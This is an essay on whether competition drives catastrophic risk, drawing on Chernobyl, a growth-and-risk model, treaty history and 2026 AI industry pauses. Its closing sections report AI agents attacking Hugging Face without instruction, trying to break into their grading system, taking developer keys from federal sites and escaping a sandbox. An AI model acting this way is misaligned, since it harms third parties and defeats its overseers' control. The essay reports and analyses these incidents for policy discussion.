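Competition is a good explanation for the contamination at Mayak, a plant in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded there after its cooling failed, and the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people. The Soviets had built the plant in a hurry to catch up with the American bomb and had at first poured its waste into a river. The American plutonium plant at Hanford also contaminated its surroundings, as one would expect if the arms race was to blame.

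Rivalry explains less about Chernobyl. In April 1986 the plant's staff were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. A grid controller had delayed the test for hours because Kyiv needed electricity, so a night shift that had not prepared for the test had to run it. The operators let the reactor become unstable, and when they pressed the shutdown button, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction. Soviet specialists had seen this effect in 1983 but had not fixed it, and the operators did not know how dangerous it could be.

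The Chernobyl reactor's design came from reactors that made plutonium for weapons, and the secrecy of the Soviet weapons program carried over to the power stations. American power reactors also had a military origin, in submarine reactors. But when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a containment building kept almost all the radioactivity inside, and Chernobyl had no such building. Both countries were in the same arms race, so Soviet cost-cutting and the lack of an independent regulator explain this difference better than the arms race does.

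The Aral Sea is the hardest case for the reply. From about 1960, Soviet planners diverted the two rivers that fed it to irrigate cotton. They expected the sea to shrink and thought the cotton was worth more than the fish. Military rivalry played some part, since cotton is used to make explosives and the government wanted to be self-sufficient in it. But Uzbekistan kept diverting water after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and by 2014 the sea's eastern basin had dried out completely.

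A planned economy can also have competition, even after private firms are abolished. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, partly to overtake British steel production within 15 years. Local officials competed for favor and promotion by falsely reporting record harvests. The state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved.

Some deadly accidents have no obvious rivalry behind them. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier returned and spread worldwide, killing about 700,000 people by one estimate. Its genes had hardly changed since about 1950, so it had probably been kept in a freezer and escaped through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

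These cases weaken the claim that competition is the main cause of accidents and pollution, but competition may still add to the risk. It also matters more for some dangers than for others. It is hard to imagine a country building thousands of nuclear warheads without a rival, but a careless laboratory can have an accident without one. AI is probably somewhere in between, since a company without competitors could still build a system it could not control.

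### Does growth make the world safer?

Competition helps drive economic growth, and growth may lower total risk even if it raises the danger for a while. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make this case with a mathematical model in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

Part of the argument is that faster progress can reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose the world must pass through ten stages of technology before it is safe, and each stage carries a 1 percent risk of extinction per year. If each stage lasts five years, the chance of survival is about 60 percent. If each lasts one year, it is about 90 percent. But if the world never reaches a safe stage, disaster comes eventually at any speed.

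The other part is about money. Poor people have good reason to accept some danger in return for a better life. As they get richer, another dollar matters less and they have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. In the model, a planner for the whole world decides each year how much of its potential output people consume and how much they give up for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but dangerous product. The main simulation uses this formula:

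yearly risk = constant × technology × (share consumed)²

If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the risk doubles. If they keep their old standard of living instead, the share consumed falls to a half and the risk becomes 2 × (½)², or half its original level. The model therefore assumes that people can always reduce the danger by putting enough of the gains from growth into safety.

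The result is a Kuznets curve, in which risk rises and then falls. In the simulation, today's risk is 0.1 percent a year. It rises for about 25 more years, until the planner starts to spend on safety, and then declines. In this scenario, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding a self-inflicted existential catastrophe forever, and jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology stopped for good at today's level, the risk would stay at 0.1 percent a year, and humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

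The conclusion that faster is safer holds only if all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of technology, and speeding up technology makes disaster certain when humanity might otherwise have survived. An AI race could resemble that example, since AI companies can work faster without speeding up treaty negotiations.

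It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each invention carries a fixed risk, developing them faster does not change the total risk. But if doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly risk, because people check their work less carefully, going faster makes disaster more likely. AI companies are spending less time on safety tests, which makes this a serious possibility.

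How much safer humanity would be if growth stopped depends on where the risk comes from. In the online discussion of an early draft, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant guessed that ending growth might cut a risk of 1 percent per century only to 0.8 percent, because most of the risk came from existing weapons and climate damage. Someone who thinks AI research is the largest danger would expect a much bigger reduction. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may well be high, though growth could still be too fast.

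### Growth among rivals

The assumption of a planner matters most here, because the real world has no planner. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, argued that markets and governments are likely to underinvest in preventing extinction, because much of the benefit goes to other countries and future generations.

The model can show how much this matters. Suppose that several equal countries each decide their own safety spending, and each counts only its own share of the loss from a disaster. Each then stops spending when another dollar of safety is no longer worth it to that country alone. With the simulation's other numbers unchanged, the equations give approximately these results:

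| Who decides on safety spending | Years until risk starts to fall | Chance of long-term survival |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for the world | 25 | 65% |
| Two equal countries | 47 | 50% |
| Ten equal countries | 105 | 11% |

Faster growth would still improve the odds in every row, because each country eventually becomes rich enough to pay for safety even out of self-interest alone. Externalities make the dangerous period longer and worse but do not reverse the paper's conclusion.

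Carl Shulman, one of the three researchers behind the 2013 race model, objected in the discussion reproduced in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that states may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however high their standard of living. A richer state can buy more weapons as well as more safety, but the table assumes that no country gains by being ahead.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a student's draft, models growth and racing together. In the model, if racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually have enough and stop, but often later than would be best for everyone. This supports the idea that wealth makes people more cautious, but it does not address Shulman's point about conquest, because a state that fears for its survival may never feel it has enough.

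The growth paper is also a poor argument against regulation, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner say. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Once the planner starts giving up output for safety, the share of potential output that people consume eventually halves about every 58 years. Real governments sacrifice far less. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Even a thousand times that amount would be less than 0.2 percent of the world's consumption.

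### Dangers of ending competition

Competition can protect people, because one competitor may succeed where another fails. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, abandoned both of its Covid-19 vaccines in January 2021 after disappointing trials. By then several competitors' vaccines were already in use. If governments had given Merck a monopoly to avoid a rushed race, the world would have waited much longer for a vaccine.

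Rivals also have reason to expose each other's mistakes. In 1948 the Soviet government effectively banned genetics in favor of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Soviet biologists who disagreed lost their jobs, and the ban lasted until the 1960s. Foreign scientists carried on with genetics, so the damage was mostly confined to the Soviet bloc. If one authority had controlled all the world's science, the error could have lasted longer and spread everywhere.

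These benefits depend on humanity surviving the first mistake. A competitor can replace a failed vaccine, but it cannot undo the escape of an uncontrollable AI system, and more developers mean more chances of an escape. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology, so the number of competitors alone does not determine it.

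Ending competition altogether would create a different danger, since a world authority of the kind Bostrom describes could turn into a tyranny that nobody could remove. Suppose such an authority cut the risk of catastrophe over a century from 10 percent to 2 percent, and that a permanent tyranny would be as bad as a catastrophe. The authority would then do more harm than good if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were above about 1 in 1,200 a year. No government has a record long enough to show that its risk is that low.

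But there are less drastic ways to limit competition. The United States let airlines set their own fares from 1978, and many went bankrupt in the price wars that followed, yet flying continued to get safer. The government had kept safety rules that applied to every airline, and independent investigators still published the causes of crashes. Limiting competition in this way was easier for airlines than it would be for AI or weapons, because a crash is visible, customers fear it, and one government could enforce the rules.

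### Would someone worse win?

Some people accept that racing is dangerous but think losing would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author of the growth paper and a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it military dominance, and he argued that a dictator with that power could rule permanently, since loyal machines would never rebel. According to Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, he also thought it insane to let a start-up build superintelligence and predicted that the US government would take over by 2027 or 2028.

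Aschenbrenner argued that an American lead would improve safety. With a lead of a year or two, the United States could spend some of that time making its systems safe, whereas a lead of a month or two would force it to hurry. The longer lead would also let it negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The 2013 race model supports part of this reasoning, because a leader far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win.

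Dario Amodei defended his proposed alliance of democracies on similar grounds in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He saw no strong reason to think AI would automatically favor democracy, so democracies would have to make sure it did. The alliance would secure the supply of chips, keep its lead and gain military superiority. It would also offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

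A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. The missile gap is also a discouraging precedent, since the United States kept building missiles after learning it was ahead.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing make it self-defeating. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. China would then have reason to attack American data centers before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, each of which causes problems for the case for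 racing:

- **China does not realize what superintelligence could do.** Then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- **The United States keeps its progress secret.** This is unlikely to work, because the data centers would be enormous and spies stole secrets even from the Manhattan Project.
- **China expects to win.** Then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

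Winning the race could still end badly for the winner. A system able to defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman also think that only a very sudden leap in ability would give one country such an advantage, and such a leap would leave little time to develop methods of control. If the system did obey, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They could use it to stage a coup, even if their country had entered the race to protect democracy.

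This is a strong argument against racing when both sides could stop, but it is weaker when the rival may go ahead regardless. In one of the paper's own examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. It will hold back if building also brings more than about an 11 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, so the decision depends heavily on how likely China is to attack.

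The replies to Aschenbrenner disagree about this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that neither country is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially while its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, but that either might take the risk if its opponent's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. If an attack is otherwise unlikely, the first danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is much smaller than it seems.

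Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about how much trust restraint requires. With the payoffs in their example, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. But they assume that being at an enemy's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state, and yet they give a state that is left behind 0, only slightly less than the 1 it gets when both race. If the payoff for being left behind were −20, the chance would have to be above 72 percent.

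That much trust would require good inspections. Katzke and Futerman expect that satellites could spot the huge data centers involved, but acknowledge that detection would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed fewer chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Its case for restraint also relies on China not appearing to race, and its evidence for that is limited to what China says and does in public.

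The replies therefore show that both countries would be better off if neither raced, but not that either should stop alone. They are also compatible with a more modest policy of protecting AI systems from theft and keeping a general lead in technology without racing to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman treat this policy as a separate choice from racing, though China might find it hard to tell the two apart.

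### Can slow institutions keep people safe?

All these arguments about winning assume that AI could quickly transform the balance of power. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

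American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work. A hospital or court that adopts AI must likewise retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Those delays give people time to notice and fix problems.

If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, the case for racing is also weaker. When a technology spreads slowly, a country that is a year behind can usually catch up, so coming second is much less frightening. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that gradual progress would let other states keep up militarily.

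But competition can change how fast institutions adopt a technology. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States had used two atomic bombs. Nuclear power stations still produced less than 2 percent of the world's electricity in 1970. The bomb came quickly because the government feared an enemy and paid whatever it cost, while civilian nuclear power had to wait for customers, regulators and engineers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the military may again be less willing to wait for a new technology, in this case AI, than civilian users such as hospitals.

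Some dangers also don't depend on slow institutions adopting AI. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen does not have to wait for hospitals to start using AI, and the OpenAI agents that broke into another AI company's systems did not need that company's consent. AI companies can use their own systems for research as soon as those systems work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, though they do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

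Some writers urge governments to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Better protecting hospital computers, for example, would help against criminals, hostile states and runaway AI systems, and a country can do it without a treaty. Such measures would do less against a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which could overwhelm defenses designed for weaker systems.

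## When have rivals managed to stop a dangerous race?

A country can protect its hospital computers by itself, but stopping a race requires at least two rivals to hold back. To study when people hold back together, economists have paid students to avoid simulated disasters. Treaties and industry agreements provide a few real cases.

### Games with a disaster in them

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund, which had to reach €120 by the end. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance, depending on the group, of losing whatever they had kept.

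If everyone pays a fair share, each player finishes with €20. If nobody pays, each player has €40 but may lose it all, so the money is worth an average of €4 when the risk of loss is 90 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. No group reached the target at 10 percent, where not paying was the better bet, and one in ten groups did at 50 percent. At 90 percent, paying a fair share was worth five times as much as not paying, yet only five of the ten groups succeeded.

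Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate, which Milinski's players could not do. They could propose a group target and announce what they would give, but they did not have to keep their word. The 400 students, in groups of ten, bought chips for a common pool. Each could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the pool held too few chips, everyone in the group lost money. Some groups knew that the danger point was 150 chips and the loss was €15, while others knew only a range for one or both.

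| What the players knew | Average chips given | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Danger point 150, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Danger point 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Danger point between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both known only as ranges | 80 | 0 of 10 |

If the danger point is 150 chips and nine players give 15 each, the tenth player saves money by also giving 15, because those chips cost €6 and prevent a €15 loss. The calculation is the same if the loss is uncertain, between €10 and €20, because it still averages €15.

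But if the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. Nobody gains by spending €1 to get 20 cents, even though the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. The cheap chips alone get the group only to 100, where disaster is still certain. The players therefore face an assurance game when the danger point is known, but a prisoner's dilemma when it is very uncertain. Players who did not know the danger point proposed an average target of about 166 chips and then gave fewer than 80.

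How much uncertainty is too much? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derive a dividing line:

widest range that allows cooperation = loss ÷ (cost of an expensive chip − its direct return to the buyer)

With their numbers, this is 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 16 chips. When the danger point lay between 145 and 155, a range of 10, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe. When it lay between 140 and 160, a range of 20, no group avoided disaster. The formula also implies that groups can cooperate under more uncertainty when the disaster would be worse. If the loss were €100, they could still cooperate with a range of 105 chips.

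Real warnings tend to arrive after people have already started cooperating or failed to. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of a late warning in a version of Milinski's ten-round game. When players knew they needed $120, 90 percent of groups raised it. When the danger point could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 percent raised that much. When a warning halfway through the game narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, the share rose to 70 percent, though with ten groups in each condition the improvement could be due to chance. Only 20 percent of the warned groups raised $132, the amount needed to be completely safe.

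These games test whether people will pay to prevent a shared disaster, but no player could win a prize by getting ahead of the others. States and companies often can, so the results may overstate how likely rivals are to cooperate in a race.

### Arms treaties, with and without checks

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control the most important parts of atomic energy. Any country that broke the rules would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no government could veto. The United States would eliminate its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and arranging checks afterward, so each side's plan required the other to take the risk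 first.

A better order of steps probably would not have saved the plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but considered no concessions on the overall plan, because they relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* includes documents from Stalin's archive that show he approved a call for international inspectors that November, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. In August 1945 he had started a crash program to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

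The partial test ban of 1963 required much less. Fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments. They had been trying to ban all tests, but instruments abroad could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. Negotiators solved the problem by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect the other's tests in the air, in space and under water from a distance, and Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text in less than two weeks.

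The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground, and France and China, which had not signed, tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

Satellites made the next agreements possible. In 1972 the superpowers froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they also strictly limited missile defenses, because such defenses would have encouraged each side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. Both promised not to interfere with the satellites used to count launchers. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both sides fitted several to each missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and each kept inspectors outside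 the other's factories.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted protection against countries such as North Korea. It left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. The remaining treaty was New START, signed in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

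New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits, as The Republic reports. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* cites an American assessment that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024 but had made no large-scale breach. The limits held fairly well for a few years without inspectors, although the United States could no longer be sure about small violations.

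In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. This left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American officials wanted a new treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and dealt with China's buildup. China refused, saying the two larger powers should cut their arsenals first. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads.

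In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but they still disagreed about who should give up what. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no arms control talks.

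The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack and germ weapons might give poorer states a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug company, ran much of the program, whose scientists prepared anthrax and smallpox for use in war.

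In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. They learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have missed some laboratories, because vaccine and weapons factories can use the same equipment, but without inspections even a country that kept the treaty had no way to prove it.

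### Saving the ozone layer

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of causing the damage. Later amendments phased CFCs out, and every country has now joined the protocol.

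The treaty succeeded even though nobody knew exactly how much CFC the atmosphere could take, which by the logic of the chip games should have made it fail. Barrett and Dannenberg credit its trade restrictions. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out to avoid the cost of changing its factories risked losing its markets and suppliers. If that loss is greater than the savings from staying out, each country wants to join as long as the others do. The treaty thus gave countries a more predictable reason to cooperate than the uncertain threat of environmental damage.

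The chemical industry also had substitutes to sell. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had fought regulation for years, but it came to support international limits in 1986 and was well placed to profit from the substitutes. From 1990, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Monitoring worked as well. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists detected the increase in air samples, which also helped them trace much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

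### Utilities and geneticists

Firms and scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without a treaty. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened the whole American nuclear industry, because another accident might have led the government to close every plant, including the safe ones. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member's reactors. It grades the plants and shares the grades with all the member companies' chief executives. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

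Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO criticized Peach Bottom, a badly run nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. Then in 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after finding operators asleep on duty, and INPO complained directly to the owner's board, which soon replaced the company's top managers. Peer pressure worked much better when a regulator backed it. Emergency shutdowns became far less common across the industry after 1980, though new regulations and experience also contributed.

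At the time, most of these utilities had local monopolies, so a company could share its safety methods without losing customers. This may have helped INPO succeed, but later competition to sell electricity did not undermine safety where inspections and regulation were already in place. Around the turn of the century, many reactors passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at those plants and improved on some measures.

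Biologists paused a line of research before any accident had happened. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They banned the riskiest experiments, and for many others they recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

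Holding back was relatively easy for Berg and his colleagues. The pause lasted about seven months, the field was small, and most of the scientists depended on public grants that could come with conditions. Berg later said that the same approach would be harder once many researchers worked for companies. The meeting also left out biological weapons, and Soviet scientists later used genetic engineering in their secret weapons program. Asilomar shows that scientists can pause, but it isn't evidence that the pause prevented a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than Berg and his colleagues had feared.

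### Which conditions recur?

| Case | Did they agree on the danger? | Could they check compliance? | Was there a substitute? | Who gained from a deal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | In public | Only with intrusive inspections | None for the Soviets | Mainly the United States at first | No deal |
| **Test ban** | Yes, on fallout | Yes, from abroad | Underground tests | Both superpowers and the public | Less fallout, more testing |
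| **Missile limits** | Mostly | Yes, by satellite and later by inspectors | Weapons the treaties left out | Both superpowers, until their aims changed | Decades of limits, then collapse |
| **Biological weapons** | Officially | No | Nuclear weapons | Both sides, but a secret cheat gained more | Massive Soviet violation |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Increasingly | Yes, from trade records and air samples | Other chemicals | Most countries and some large producers | Nearly complete phaseout |
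| **INPO** | Yes | Yes, by peers | Not needed | Every utility | Lasting cooperation |
| **Asilomar** | Enough to pause | Partly, by funders and colleagues | Safer experiments | Scientists who wanted to keep public trust | Brief pause, lasting rules |

Truman and Stalin both said publicly that atomic weapons should be under control, but agreeing about the danger did not stop the race. The deals that lasted usually had some way to check compliance and let the parties keep most of what they valued, often by leaving a loophole. The test ban and the missile freeze succeeded partly because generals could continue the race in another form.

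Inspections can be a result of cooperation as well as a cause. In 1963 the Soviets would not allow seven inspections a year, but in 1987 they agreed to let Americans monitor a missile factory. Inspection methods had improved, but the bigger change was that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a deal. A government that has decided to keep racing will find a reason to reject almost any inspection.

Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since the favorable conditions tend to occur together. The cases are also famous, and talks that quietly failed are easy to overlook. Three of the clearest successes, Montreal, INPO and Asilomar, did not require anyone to give up military power. The missile treaties did, but both superpowers already had enough weapons to destroy each other when they signed them.

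### How AI compares

AI meets these conditions only in part. Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, but that is not an agreement on what the guardrails should prevent. Nobody knows at what level of ability AI would escape human control, or even how likely this is at different levels. In the experiment *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula gives some reason for hope, because a loss as large as human extinction could justify restraint even if the danger point were very uncertain. But the prospect of extinction would influence only leaders who believed it was possible. Governments could also follow the Montreal approach by setting a limit themselves and penalizing anyone who crossed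 it, without waiting for scientists to find the real danger point.

Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles because missiles have few peaceful uses, while the same computers can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, since a vaccine plant can also make them. But large data centers are easier to find than a hidden laboratory, so limits on AI are easier to verify than limits on biological weapons.

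A substitute exists for much of what people want from AI. Specialized systems can help design drugs or detect tumors without acting independently in the world. Slower development would still deliver most of AI's benefits eventually. But neither alternative would satisfy a government that wants military superiority, or a company whose investors expect it to build superintelligence first.

The leading AI developers would also lose more from a deal than DuPont or the nuclear utilities did. DuPont could sell other chemicals, and a utility kept its customers no matter what it told other utilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers with products that improve every few months. They would have a stronger reason to police each other if an accident at one threatened to close them all, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities, but no AI accident has yet posed that threat.

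## Can competing AI companies slow down together?

The claim that no competitor can safely hold back is hard to test while everyone is racing. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some of their training, and their leaders called for industry-wide limits. But both companies also kept releasing stronger models, so the year was a real but imperfect test of the claim.

### Offers with conditions

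Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone in February, then said in June that it expected to slow down if the other frontier companies verifiably did the same. This is much like what a player in an assurance game would say. OpenAI instead proposed federal rules in a blueprint that Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates to June 2, the week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. At the time, two members of Congress were circulating a bipartisan draft law, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI argued that democratic processes should settle the rules, and that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate.

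Neither position committed anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic could wait for its rivals, and OpenAI could wait for Congress.

On July 28, 1,134 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means limiting how fast AI's abilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

Employees have some power over these companies because the companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how, when recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, but the mechanism is plausible, and a rival that ignores it can lose researchers.

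### Pauses after an attack

That summer OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a rival's account of the incident. A large group of agents worked together to attack targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

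OpenAI halted training of its newest models in July, after disclosing the attack. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic also paused some of its training in late summer. But OpenAI was still launching products. It announced Astra, its most capable model so far, the day before Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in early September.

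A second halt followed within weeks. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Hours later the company paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. OpenAI later said it had paused because an agent had escaped its sandbox, an isolated system meant to contain it.

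These pauses show that a leading developer can withstand a temporary stop when its own product is going wrong in public. They are weaker evidence that it would stop before anything had gone wrong, as preventing a global disaster would require.

### Three steps and a signing ceremony

Amodei published the first of his two essays on September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He said he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human direction. He wrote that such self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

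Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
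3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, where they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to having evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for anyone else. This step is the most useful for building trust, because a company that can hide its newest system can race during a supposed pause. Evaluators inside the company might notice a hidden system that visitors who test only finished products would miss.

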